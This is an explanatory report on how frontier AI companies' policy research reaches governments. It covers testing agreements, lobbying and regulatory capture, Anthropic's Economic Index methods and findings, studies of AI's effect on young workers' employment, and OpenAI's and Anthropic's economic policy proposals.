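# AI policy research at frontier labs: how companies prepare governments for rapid AI progress

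## What AI companies' policy research is and why governments use it

AI policy research gathers evidence about artificial intelligence, or designs options for dealing with it, to inform public decisions. Universities, think tanks and government institutes do this research, and so do frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies publish figures on how people use their products at work. They also test their own models for the ability to break into computers or help build weapons, and they write tax plans and draft bills. Governments use this work because the companies often have information that nobody else has, and because AI changes faster than legislatures usually act. But these companies also gain or lose money depending on what governments decide.

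Advocacy is work meant to bring about a particular public decision, and it includes lobbying, public campaigns and election spending. It often accompanies research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out in June 2026 with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a framework for dealing with job losses, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing".

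### Four kinds of work

Some of the research measures what models can do and forecasts what they will be able to do next. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests the company's models to find the limits of their abilities. *Policy*, a page that sets out Anthropic's positions, reports one result: in 2026 the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used operating systems, web browsers and open-source software.

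Other teams measure AI's effects on society. OpenAI's economists have reported that AI use could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, a finding mentioned in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

Companies also design laws and programmes. Anthropic's plan for the labour market, as summarised in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), includes tax incentives, a wider social safety net and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one.

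The remaining kind of work is about whether courts, agencies and legislatures can cope with the technology at all. Matt Botvinick, a fellow at Yale Law School who used to direct research at Google DeepMind, leads one such project on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic.

Outsiders have the most trouble checking the research that depends on what only the companies have. They would need access to an unreleased model to verify a claim about what it can do, and to the company's logs to verify a claim about how millions of people use its chatbot. A wage-insurance plan is much easier to check, because its reasoning is on the page and any economist can critique it.

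### How the work reaches officials

The simplest channel is publication. Anyone can read and criticize a report, an essay or a system card (a document released with a model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards), but the company decides what to include and when to publish.

In private briefings, company staff tell officials things they would not put in print, such as the abilities of an unreleased model or a security hole that nobody has fixed yet. Briefings are fast and can be very detailed, but they leave little for outsiders to examine. Companies' written promises to brief governments can be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published plans for managing severe risks, gives one developer half marks for sharing information with governments and industry peers. The developer says it will "aim to share relevant information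 with appropriate government authorities" once it has judged that a model has crossed a danger level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The paper calls this wording fairly vague. The company decides both whether a model has crossed that level and what information to share.

Testing agreements let government specialists examine a company's models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers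 may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions are useful because testers learn little about what a model could do without safeguards if it only refuses their requests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the May agreements, some of them on unreleased systems. Testing agreements reduce officials' reliance on companies' own claims more than any other channel does, but they are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw.

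At a hearing, legislators question a company witness on the public record. Hearings can lead to company commitments. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that several frontier developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 after a series of hearings in Congress and a meeting with the administration.

Written consultations are more formal. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence in consultation submissions, describes the American procedure. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments before it issues the final rule, but it need not follow them. Agencies also issue requests for information, and most post the replies on a public website.

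American law doesn't count several of these channels as lobbying. Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 because it believed that disclosing the efforts of paid lobbyists "will increase public confidence in the integrity of Government" (U.S. Code, 2018). But the Act exempts testimony to a congressional committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and replies to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal (U.S. Code, 2002). A company can therefore give officials a great deal of research without making a "lobbying contact" as the law defines it.

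Companies also help with bills by commenting on drafts, suggesting wording, publishing model text that a sponsor can adopt, and endorsing the result. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose safety information. According to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI also influenced the California and New York laws. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism," meaning that if enough large states adopt similar rules, those rules become a national standard in practice, even if Congress doesn't act.

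AI companies also fund outside research through grants. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program pays independent researchers to study AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy, and the company says it is investing $350 million in policy trials and in partnerships with governments, nonprofits and universities. Outside authors can reach conclusions the funder dislikes, which is an advantage over in-house work, but the funder still has a lot of influence over which questions get money. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that compares AI companies' funding of academics with the practices of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

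Election spending affects who will be in office to read policy research, although it doesn't deliver any research itself. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

### Where the researchers sit

A company's public affairs staff deal with governments, journalists and the public. Part of their work is lobbying, which means pressing officials for particular decisions. An outsider can get some idea of the pressures a finding may face before publication from how close the researchers are to these staff within the company.

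Anthropic does much of its research in a unit called the Anthropic Institute. A separate Public Policy team handles subjects on which Anthropic says it has "defined priorities and perspectives", including model safety, export controls, infrastructure and household electricity bills. Sarah Heck, who heads the team, once worked on policy at the White House National Security Council.

At OpenAI the economists seem to have moved closer to public affairs. In 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the company's team on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving the team's economic research group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji (Fortune, 2024). Citing a WIRED investigation, Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answers to Lehane, who runs global affairs. It also reports that a departing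 economist described the research team as more or less the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI denies suppressing research and says it has expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Policy staff tend to come from politics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, as vice president of global policy. In September 2026, Curi reported three more hires for work in the states, including a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and a former aide to the Republican speaker of Georgia's House.

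OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was too sweeping when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying total also looks small next to the $350 million that Anthropic has set aside for trials and partnerships, whatever period that sum covers, so judging a lab's influence from its lobbying disclosures alone would miss most of the money.

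### Why governments depend on it

One reason governments use this research is that AI is advancing faster than they can pass laws. Amodei's essay opens by comparing the political system to Treebeard, the walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to pass a single law. In mid-2022, Amodei writes, AI models struggled to produce even one sensible line of code, but by mid-2026 they were writing most of the software at the big AI developers. If the trends hold for another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

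That last forecast comes from a man who sells AI, but he isn't the only source for the mismatch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 independent experts, also finds that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years. Its example is rules that apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold that made sense when legislators wrote it can therefore miss the models they were worried about.

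The other main reason is information asymmetry, meaning that a company knows more about its systems than the government that must judge them. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues point out that they keep much of this private. Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can't fill the gap by building a comparable model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also use systems internally that are more capable than any the public can buy.

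*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with regulating AI systems that companies use internally. A regulator may need to know how much computing power a company used, or what a system can do, to show that the law covers the company, but it can't demand that information until it has shown this. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so regulators have to work out for themselves which developers it covers. In the meantime, officials rely on what companies choose to disclose and what whistleblowers risk their careers to report.

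The companies don't fully understand their models, though. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers can't always predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given output. On some questions both the company and the government are guessing, although the company has better data.

Both reasons reflect an older problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are plain, people and businesses have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

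Amodei uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain Anthropic's record. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. So it backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and hoped the evidence would support more targeted laws later. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had arrived and wanted government to be able to block a dangerous model's release. This sequence seems reasonable, but for several years the company supported the kind of law that burdens developers least, and the essay alone isn't enough to determine how much that influenced its position.

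*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) disputes that governments need to keep up with AI. It argues that legislators have met new technologies with panic since the printing press, and that they can't gather enough knowledge to write good rules for something that moves this fast. General law already punishes fraud and compensates people for injury, and courts can extend it case by case. If Dickinson is right, governments need much less advice from AI companies than they now take. The argument is strongest for harms like defamation, which a court can largely remedy afterwards. It's weaker for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to mass death, injury or damage, because there may be nobody left to compensate and no company rich enough to pay.

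### Capture, advocates and brokers

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the interests of the firms they govern. In a classic statement from 1971, which Dickinson quotes, the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture can happen without bribes or officials seeking industry jobs. It "need not be a corrupt" process, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An agency that lacks the staff or expertise to judge a technology turns to people who can, and most of them work for the industry. After enough meetings, the officials may come to see the problem much as the industry does.

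Capture can also produce strict rules. Dickinson warns that laws aimed at a particular technology tend to favour established firms, which can afford to comply when a start-up can't. So a frontier lab's request for tougher regulation doesn't by itself show that the lab is putting the public first. But Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't establish capture either. The group may have been right, or the officials may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

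Roger Pielke, a political scientist, offers terms for what the advisers themselves are doing. In *SERIES*, a set of posts on the roles that experts play in politics, Pielke defines an issue advocate as someone who tries to reduce the available choices, often to one, and an honest broker as someone who tries to clarify the choices or add to them. Pielke's example of an honest broker is a travel website, which lists the flights and leaves the traveller to pick. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a "noble role in any democracy" and directs the main criticism at "stealth" advocates, who present a campaign as neutral science.

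Whether a company can be an honest broker depends on the definition. *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, interprets the broker as having no stake in the outcome, which would rule out every frontier lab. Pielke's own definition is based on what the adviser does with the options, so a company might sometimes qualify. A company can also act as a broker in one document and an advocate in another. Anthropic's economic framework goes some way towards brokering by describing different policies for different degrees of disruption, but its proposal for testing frontier models is plain advocacy for one particular regime.

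Pielke thinks brokering is best left to committees, because no single expert sees an issue from every side. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to this model, because over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers and it makes no policy recommendations. But a committee still needs facts about frontier models, and companies hold some of them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the report, which lists undisclosed company information among the obstacles to good policy.

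A company can be sincere and well informed and still be biased. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at a frontier lab, so their colleagues will rarely challenge that premise. The researchers study questions that the company's data can answer, and they know far more about people who use its product than about people who don't. A proposal that suits the business will usually pass internal review more easily than one that would hurt it.

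Anthropic supports strict controls on exports of advanced chips, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, though this overlap doesn't prove anything about its motive. The company has also promised to cover the rises in electricity prices that its data centres cause, which costs it money but probably makes new data centres easier to build. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told colleagues that the company is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that people therefore expect it to take responsibility for outcomes, according to remarks quoted by eWeek. Taking responsibility could mean trying harder to fix a harm that the researchers have found, but it could also mean being more hesitant to publish the finding.

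Schuett and colleagues start from this dilemma. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that developers' incentives don't match the public interest and regulators lack expertise and information. They conclude that governments should set broad principles first, closely monitor how companies carry them out, and urgently build up their own expertise. Until governments have that expertise, officials have to judge each piece of company advice separately, and five questions help them do so.

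1. What did the company know? This covers what it had measured and what it was only forecasting, and also what it knew but held back.
2. What did it propose, and did it offer officials several options or press for one?
3. By which channel did the work reach government? A published report and a closed briefing can contain the same facts and leave very different traces.
4. What did government do? Officials may adopt a proposal, change it or ignore it, and sometimes they were already heading that way.
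5. Who could check the company's claims, with what access, and could they publish the answer if it was unwelcome?

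## Anthropic's Economic Index: measuring AI's effect on work from usage data

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic published the first report in February 2025 and the latest edition in June 2026. The index draws on the company's own record of conversations, which governments don't have. Officials can use a labour force survey to find out how many programmers have jobs, but not how many of them used a chatbot for debugging last week. Anthropic (2026) says it wants researchers and policymakers to "have adequate time to prepare". The company's economic framework also depends on knowing how much disruption there has been.

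### From a conversation to a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the first Index report, explains how a conversation with Claude becomes a statistic. Suppose the office manager of a plumbing firm asks Claude in December 2024 for a letter to a customer whose bill is ninety days overdue. The draft sounds harsh, so she asks for a gentler one that offers payment in instalments, and copies the second version into an email.

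For most of the analysis, the researchers sampled one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024. They included only conversations from the Free and Pro plans, so the letter could be in the sample if the office manager has a personal account, but not if the firm has a business plan. They also excluded the API, the programming interface companies use to build Claude into their own software.

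Anthropic's researchers see only totals, not the letter itself, because they use a tool called Clio (now Anthropic Insights) that has Claude process each conversation. Anthropic compares the tool to Google Trends. A small version of Claude first answers a yes-or-no question about whether the conversation possibly involves an occupational task, which the letter clearly does. Claude then works from a summary that leaves out the names of the customer and the firm, perhaps "help with writing to a customer about a late payment".

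Claude next matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the tasks people in them perform. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to fit into one prompt, so Handa and colleagues used Claude to arrange them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups in the middle and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude picks a broad group for each conversation, then a narrower group inside it, and then one task. It might place the office manager's letter under business and finance, and then match it to a task about notifying customers of overdue accounts. If O\*NET lists that task under two occupations, each gets half the conversation, so the letter could count partly as debt collectors' work.

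To protect privacy, the researchers drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. They can then report each remaining task's share of all conversations.

Claude also sorts each conversation by how the person and the AI worked together. Automation means that the AI does the task with little human involvement, and augmentation means that it helps a person do the task. Handa and colleagues count two patterns as automation:

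- **Directive:** the user hands over the whole task.
- **Feedback loop:** the user reports back what happened, such as an error message, until the result works.

They count three as augmentation:

- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude refine something together.
- **Learning:** the user wants to understand something.
- **Validation:** the user asks Claude to check work they have already done.

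The office manager asked for changes, so the letter probably counts as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. If she had softened the first draft herself in her email program, the conversation would have looked directive, just as it would if she had sent the harsh version unread. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured.

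The boundary between the categories is also blurry. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates a feedback loop with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The office manager did nearly the same thing, so the letter would count as automation.

Handa and colleagues tested Claude's sorting by checking 150 conversations by hand for the task match and 150 for the collaboration pattern. They could read these conversations because the users had submitted feedback on them. Claude had chosen an acceptable task 86% of the time at the most detailed level and 95.3% at the broadest, and the best collaboration pattern 90.7% of the time. That accuracy is decent, but with samples this small, the 86% and the 90.7% could each be off by about five percentage points through chance alone. People who send feedback also may not be typical users.

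### What the reports have found

In the first report, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which account for about 4% of US employment, made up 37.2% of conversations. Handa and colleagues classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Use was highest for tasks from fairly well-paid jobs such as programming, and low for those of both waiters and anaesthetists, who mostly work with their hands or in person.

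They also found that about 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, while only about 4% had it in three-quarters or more. It's easy to read too much into these figures, because a task counted as having AI use once it passed the privacy threshold of 15 conversations in a million. The users also didn't need to work in the occupation, so someone planning their own diet could add to the count for dietitians.

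The method has changed a lot since then. In September 2025 Anthropic added a large part of its API traffic and found that 77% of business use there was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, the consumer service. The gap makes sense because a company's software can send Claude thousands of requests without anyone discussing the answers in a chat window. The 57% in the first report described consumers, so it left out the customers most likely to be automating work.

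In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced "economic primitives", simple measures that include how complex a task is, how much autonomy the user gives Claude and whether Claude succeeds. Claude also makes these judgements. Augmentation on Claude.ai had fallen to 52% from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic's researchers sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million from the API, all from one week in February. Computer and mathematical tasks were still the largest group on Claude.ai, at 35%, and Anthropic reports that augmentation had risen slightly. But coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, so a trend on Claude.ai may partly reflect that shift. Much of the API traffic came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which works through many steps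 by itself. Claude Code splits one job into many small requests that the Index labels as separate tasks, so a "task" on the API may be only a small part of what a person would call one.

By then, Claude had performed at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. This figure is cumulative, counting tasks seen in any edition so far, so it can hardly fall. The rise from 36% in the first report therefore doesn't show that AI use had spread by a third. The figure barely changed between the January and March editions.

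Anthropic's researchers changed their methods for the June edition in response to the spread of agents. They now sample conversations continuously instead of using seven-day samples, and a new classifier records what each conversation produces. The most common outputs in chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work, were explanations (17% of conversations) and documents or reports (15%). Claude also rated its own autonomy from 1 to 5, and its ratings were higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for almost every kind of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The same person's work might therefore count as augmented or automated depending on which Anthropic product they used.

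Anthropic also surveyed users about what they think is happening to their jobs, which logs don't show, and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, which is slightly below the ordinary rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%.

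The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegation may help them, or enthusiasts may delegate more, and controlling for how long people had used Claude didn't show which explanation was right. The respondents were also far from typical workers, since about 30% had computing jobs and only 12% were women.

### How ChatGPT's users differ

A year and a half of Claude data might still be a poor guide to AI users in general. The best comparison comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a service with 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Chatterji is the OpenAI chief economist whose team was later the subject of a dispute over what it could publish.

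The method resembles Anthropic's. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, mostly from May 2024 to June 2025, and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, a language model classified the messages, and none of the researchers saw the text. They excluded people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and privacy-minded people may be especially likely to opt out.

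Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, against 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues think the gap exists partly because the two services attract different people, and partly because Anthropic had filtered out conversations with no occupational task. The filter can't explain the whole gap. By June 2025, 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work, so even if every programming message had been work-related, programming would have made up only about a sixth of work use, half the share on Claude.

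That 27% was down from 47% a year earlier because personal use of ChatGPT grew faster than work use. The number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Any share in the Economic Index can likewise fall while the underlying total rises.

OpenAI's researchers sorted messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). Asking means seeking information or advice, and doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something. Doing made up 56% of work messages. These categories don't correspond to Anthropic's automation and augmentation, because a request for a letter counts as doing whether the user accepts the first draft or asks for many revisions. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT probably creates much of its economic value by helping people make decisions, which would be harder to conclude from Claude's coding-heavy traffic.

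OpenAI's researchers could also link messages from about 130,000 users to broad categories of employment and education, without seeing individual records. The first Index report had no comparable data, so its researchers could identify a task that debt collectors do, but not whether the user was a debt collector.

### Whether AI is costing people jobs

None of these figures measures job loss. A programmer who uses Claude all day may become more valuable, or their employer may find it needs fewer programmers. To find out which, economists have to combine usage data with employment records.

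Anthropic's economists use Claude usage data to estimate how exposed each job is to AI, a measure they call observed exposure. They start from an earlier estimate, by outside researchers and OpenAI staff, of which O\*NET tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. Then they check which of these tasks appear often enough in work-related Claude traffic. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, and average the results by the time each task takes up in a job. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Across all computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure.

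They then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it should catch a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a gradual rise.

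Workers aged 22 to 25 were a possible exception. Their rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Older workers showed no such drop.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already reported a similar result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), using ADP payroll records, a much larger source that covers millions of American workers. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. A year later, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they put the gap at 19%.

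The 13% and 19% figures aren't directly comparable. On the newer measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points, not six. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, but this doesn't mean that nearly a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

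This helps explain why Anthropic's economists could find flat unemployment at the same time. A graduate who never gets a first programming job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may return to university or take other work instead of being counted as an unemployed programmer.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. The gap persists when the Stanford team leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. That seems right, because there is fairly strong evidence that young people in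 exposed jobs are falling behind but only suggestive evidence that AI is the main reason.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs a public dashboard that sorts occupations by the Economic Index's measures. Employment has fallen or grown less in occupations where more of the AI use is automation, while the share of use that is augmentation shows no clear relationship with employment. The automation measure therefore seems to capture something real about jobs, despite the difficulty of classifying cases such as half-edited letters.

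Anthropic's more recent research also points towards weaker hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior roles make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company would not invent such findings to reassure the public. An AI developer and its customers are not representative of the economy, but they may show what other employers will do later.

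### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes much of the data in *EconomicIndex* (2025), a repository on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. It holds files for successive editions, including the split between automation and augmentation by occupation. The MIT licence lets anyone reuse the files for almost any purpose. An economist can download the task shares, redo Anthropic's calculations and combine the shares with other records, as the Stanford team did.

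An economist using the published files can't reclassify the conversations behind them. If Claude consistently mislabels heavily edited letters as automation, the files will contain the error but no way to find it. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets, but it means that the only classification of how people use Claude comes from Claude itself.

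Anthropic also has an interest in whether its data show AI augmenting workers or replacing them. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards augmenting workers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory added. If Anthropic does try, the augmentation share will also measure how well it is succeeding.

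In spring 2026 Anthropic tested a partial remedy by letting three outside groups design their own studies and run them through Anthropic Insights, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

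The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude gave them. The Index's augmentation share is much lower, at about half. Both results can be true because a person can direct the work and still delegate it. The findings depend heavily on which question researchers ask Claude to answer.

The outside groups didn't see any raw conversations either, only categories and percentages. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outsiders couldn't, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there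 gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. So the pilot gave outsiders more freedom to choose what to study, but did much less to help them verify the classification.

Anthropic accepts that its data gives only a partial picture. Handa and colleagues called the first report an "imperfect snapshot" and hoped that other organisations would also share usage data. After the pilot, the company wrote that understanding AI's effects on society is "too big a job for AI companies alone".

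It's unclear whether any statistical agency or legislature has used the Index. The Index itself depends on government statistics, since it takes its list of tasks from the Department of Labor's O\*NET database and its wage figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An agency that wanted a national picture of AI at work would need similar usage records from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's researchers also matched messages to O\*NET, which would make the records easier to compare, but the agency would have to get the companies to agree on what counts as automation.

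## Two company plans for the economy: OpenAI's industrial policy and Anthropic's framework

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for what the US government should do if AI takes people's jobs or moves income from workers to the owners of companies. On 6 April OpenAI released "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper with 20 ideas. Anthropic followed in June with its Economic Policy Framework, which matches proposals to the unemployment rate. Both companies want ordinary people to own a share of the AI boom and want stronger unemployment benefits. They differ mainly on when the government should act and how soon it should tax companies like themselves.

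### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI wrote its paper to prepare for superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company thinks the transition to superintelligence has begun because its systems have gone from handling tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the paper's ideas, eleven about the economy and nine about safety and oversight.

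The most ambitious economic idea is a Public Wealth Fund. It would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. If AI moves income from wages to profits, most people will therefore have few dividends to make up for their lost wages.

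OpenAI doesn't say where the fund would get its money, a big gap that it leaves for policymakers and AI companies to fill together. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere proposed that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). At that value, it would give up about $21 billion of shares in the first year, or a little over $60 for each American.

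The tax proposals address a related problem, the loss of tax revenue when software replaces workers. The United States funds Social Security and part of Medicare with payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages. If a firm replaces someone earning $60,000 with software, and that person doesn't find another job, the government loses about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes as well as the income tax. If the firm's profits rise, the government recovers some of this, but usually not all, because the United States taxes capital more lightly than labour. OpenAI suggests relying more on taxing capital, through "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income taxes or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). It also suggests exploring taxes on automated labour.

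OpenAI wants benefits to be portable, so that healthcare, retirement savings and training follow workers from job to job. This would help people who change or lose jobs. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a layoff can end their health coverage as well as their pay.

The company is more precise about working hours. It wants employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and to keep the shorter week if output doesn't fall. Moving from 40 hours to 32 raises the cost of each hour by 25%, so workers would have to produce 25% more per hour for the employer to break even. Such a gain seems plausible in some office jobs but much less plausible for a nurse on a ward.

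OpenAI also wants faster safety nets. Existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, would first have to work well at scale. Extra cash, training vouchers and wage insurance would then start automatically when measures of disruption crossed set thresholds, and stop when conditions settled, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI leaves the measures and thresholds to policymakers, who would have to choose them beforehand.

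### The 400 responses and the grants

OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked for comments by email. On the web page that accompanied the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI also promised discussions at a new workshop in Washington and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Organisations could apply from 12 May to 28 June. In the application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI asked them to name a proposal that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge".

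On 9 June OpenAI announced that it had received more than 400 responses and was closing the inbox. It's unclear whether these were comments, grant applications or a mixture. The June notice suggests that they were emails to the inbox, but in August the company wrote that more than 400 people and organisations had answered its "call for proposals". Neither announcement summarises what people thought of the ideas. Unlike most federal consultations, a company's inbox leaves no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the responses changed OpenAI's views.

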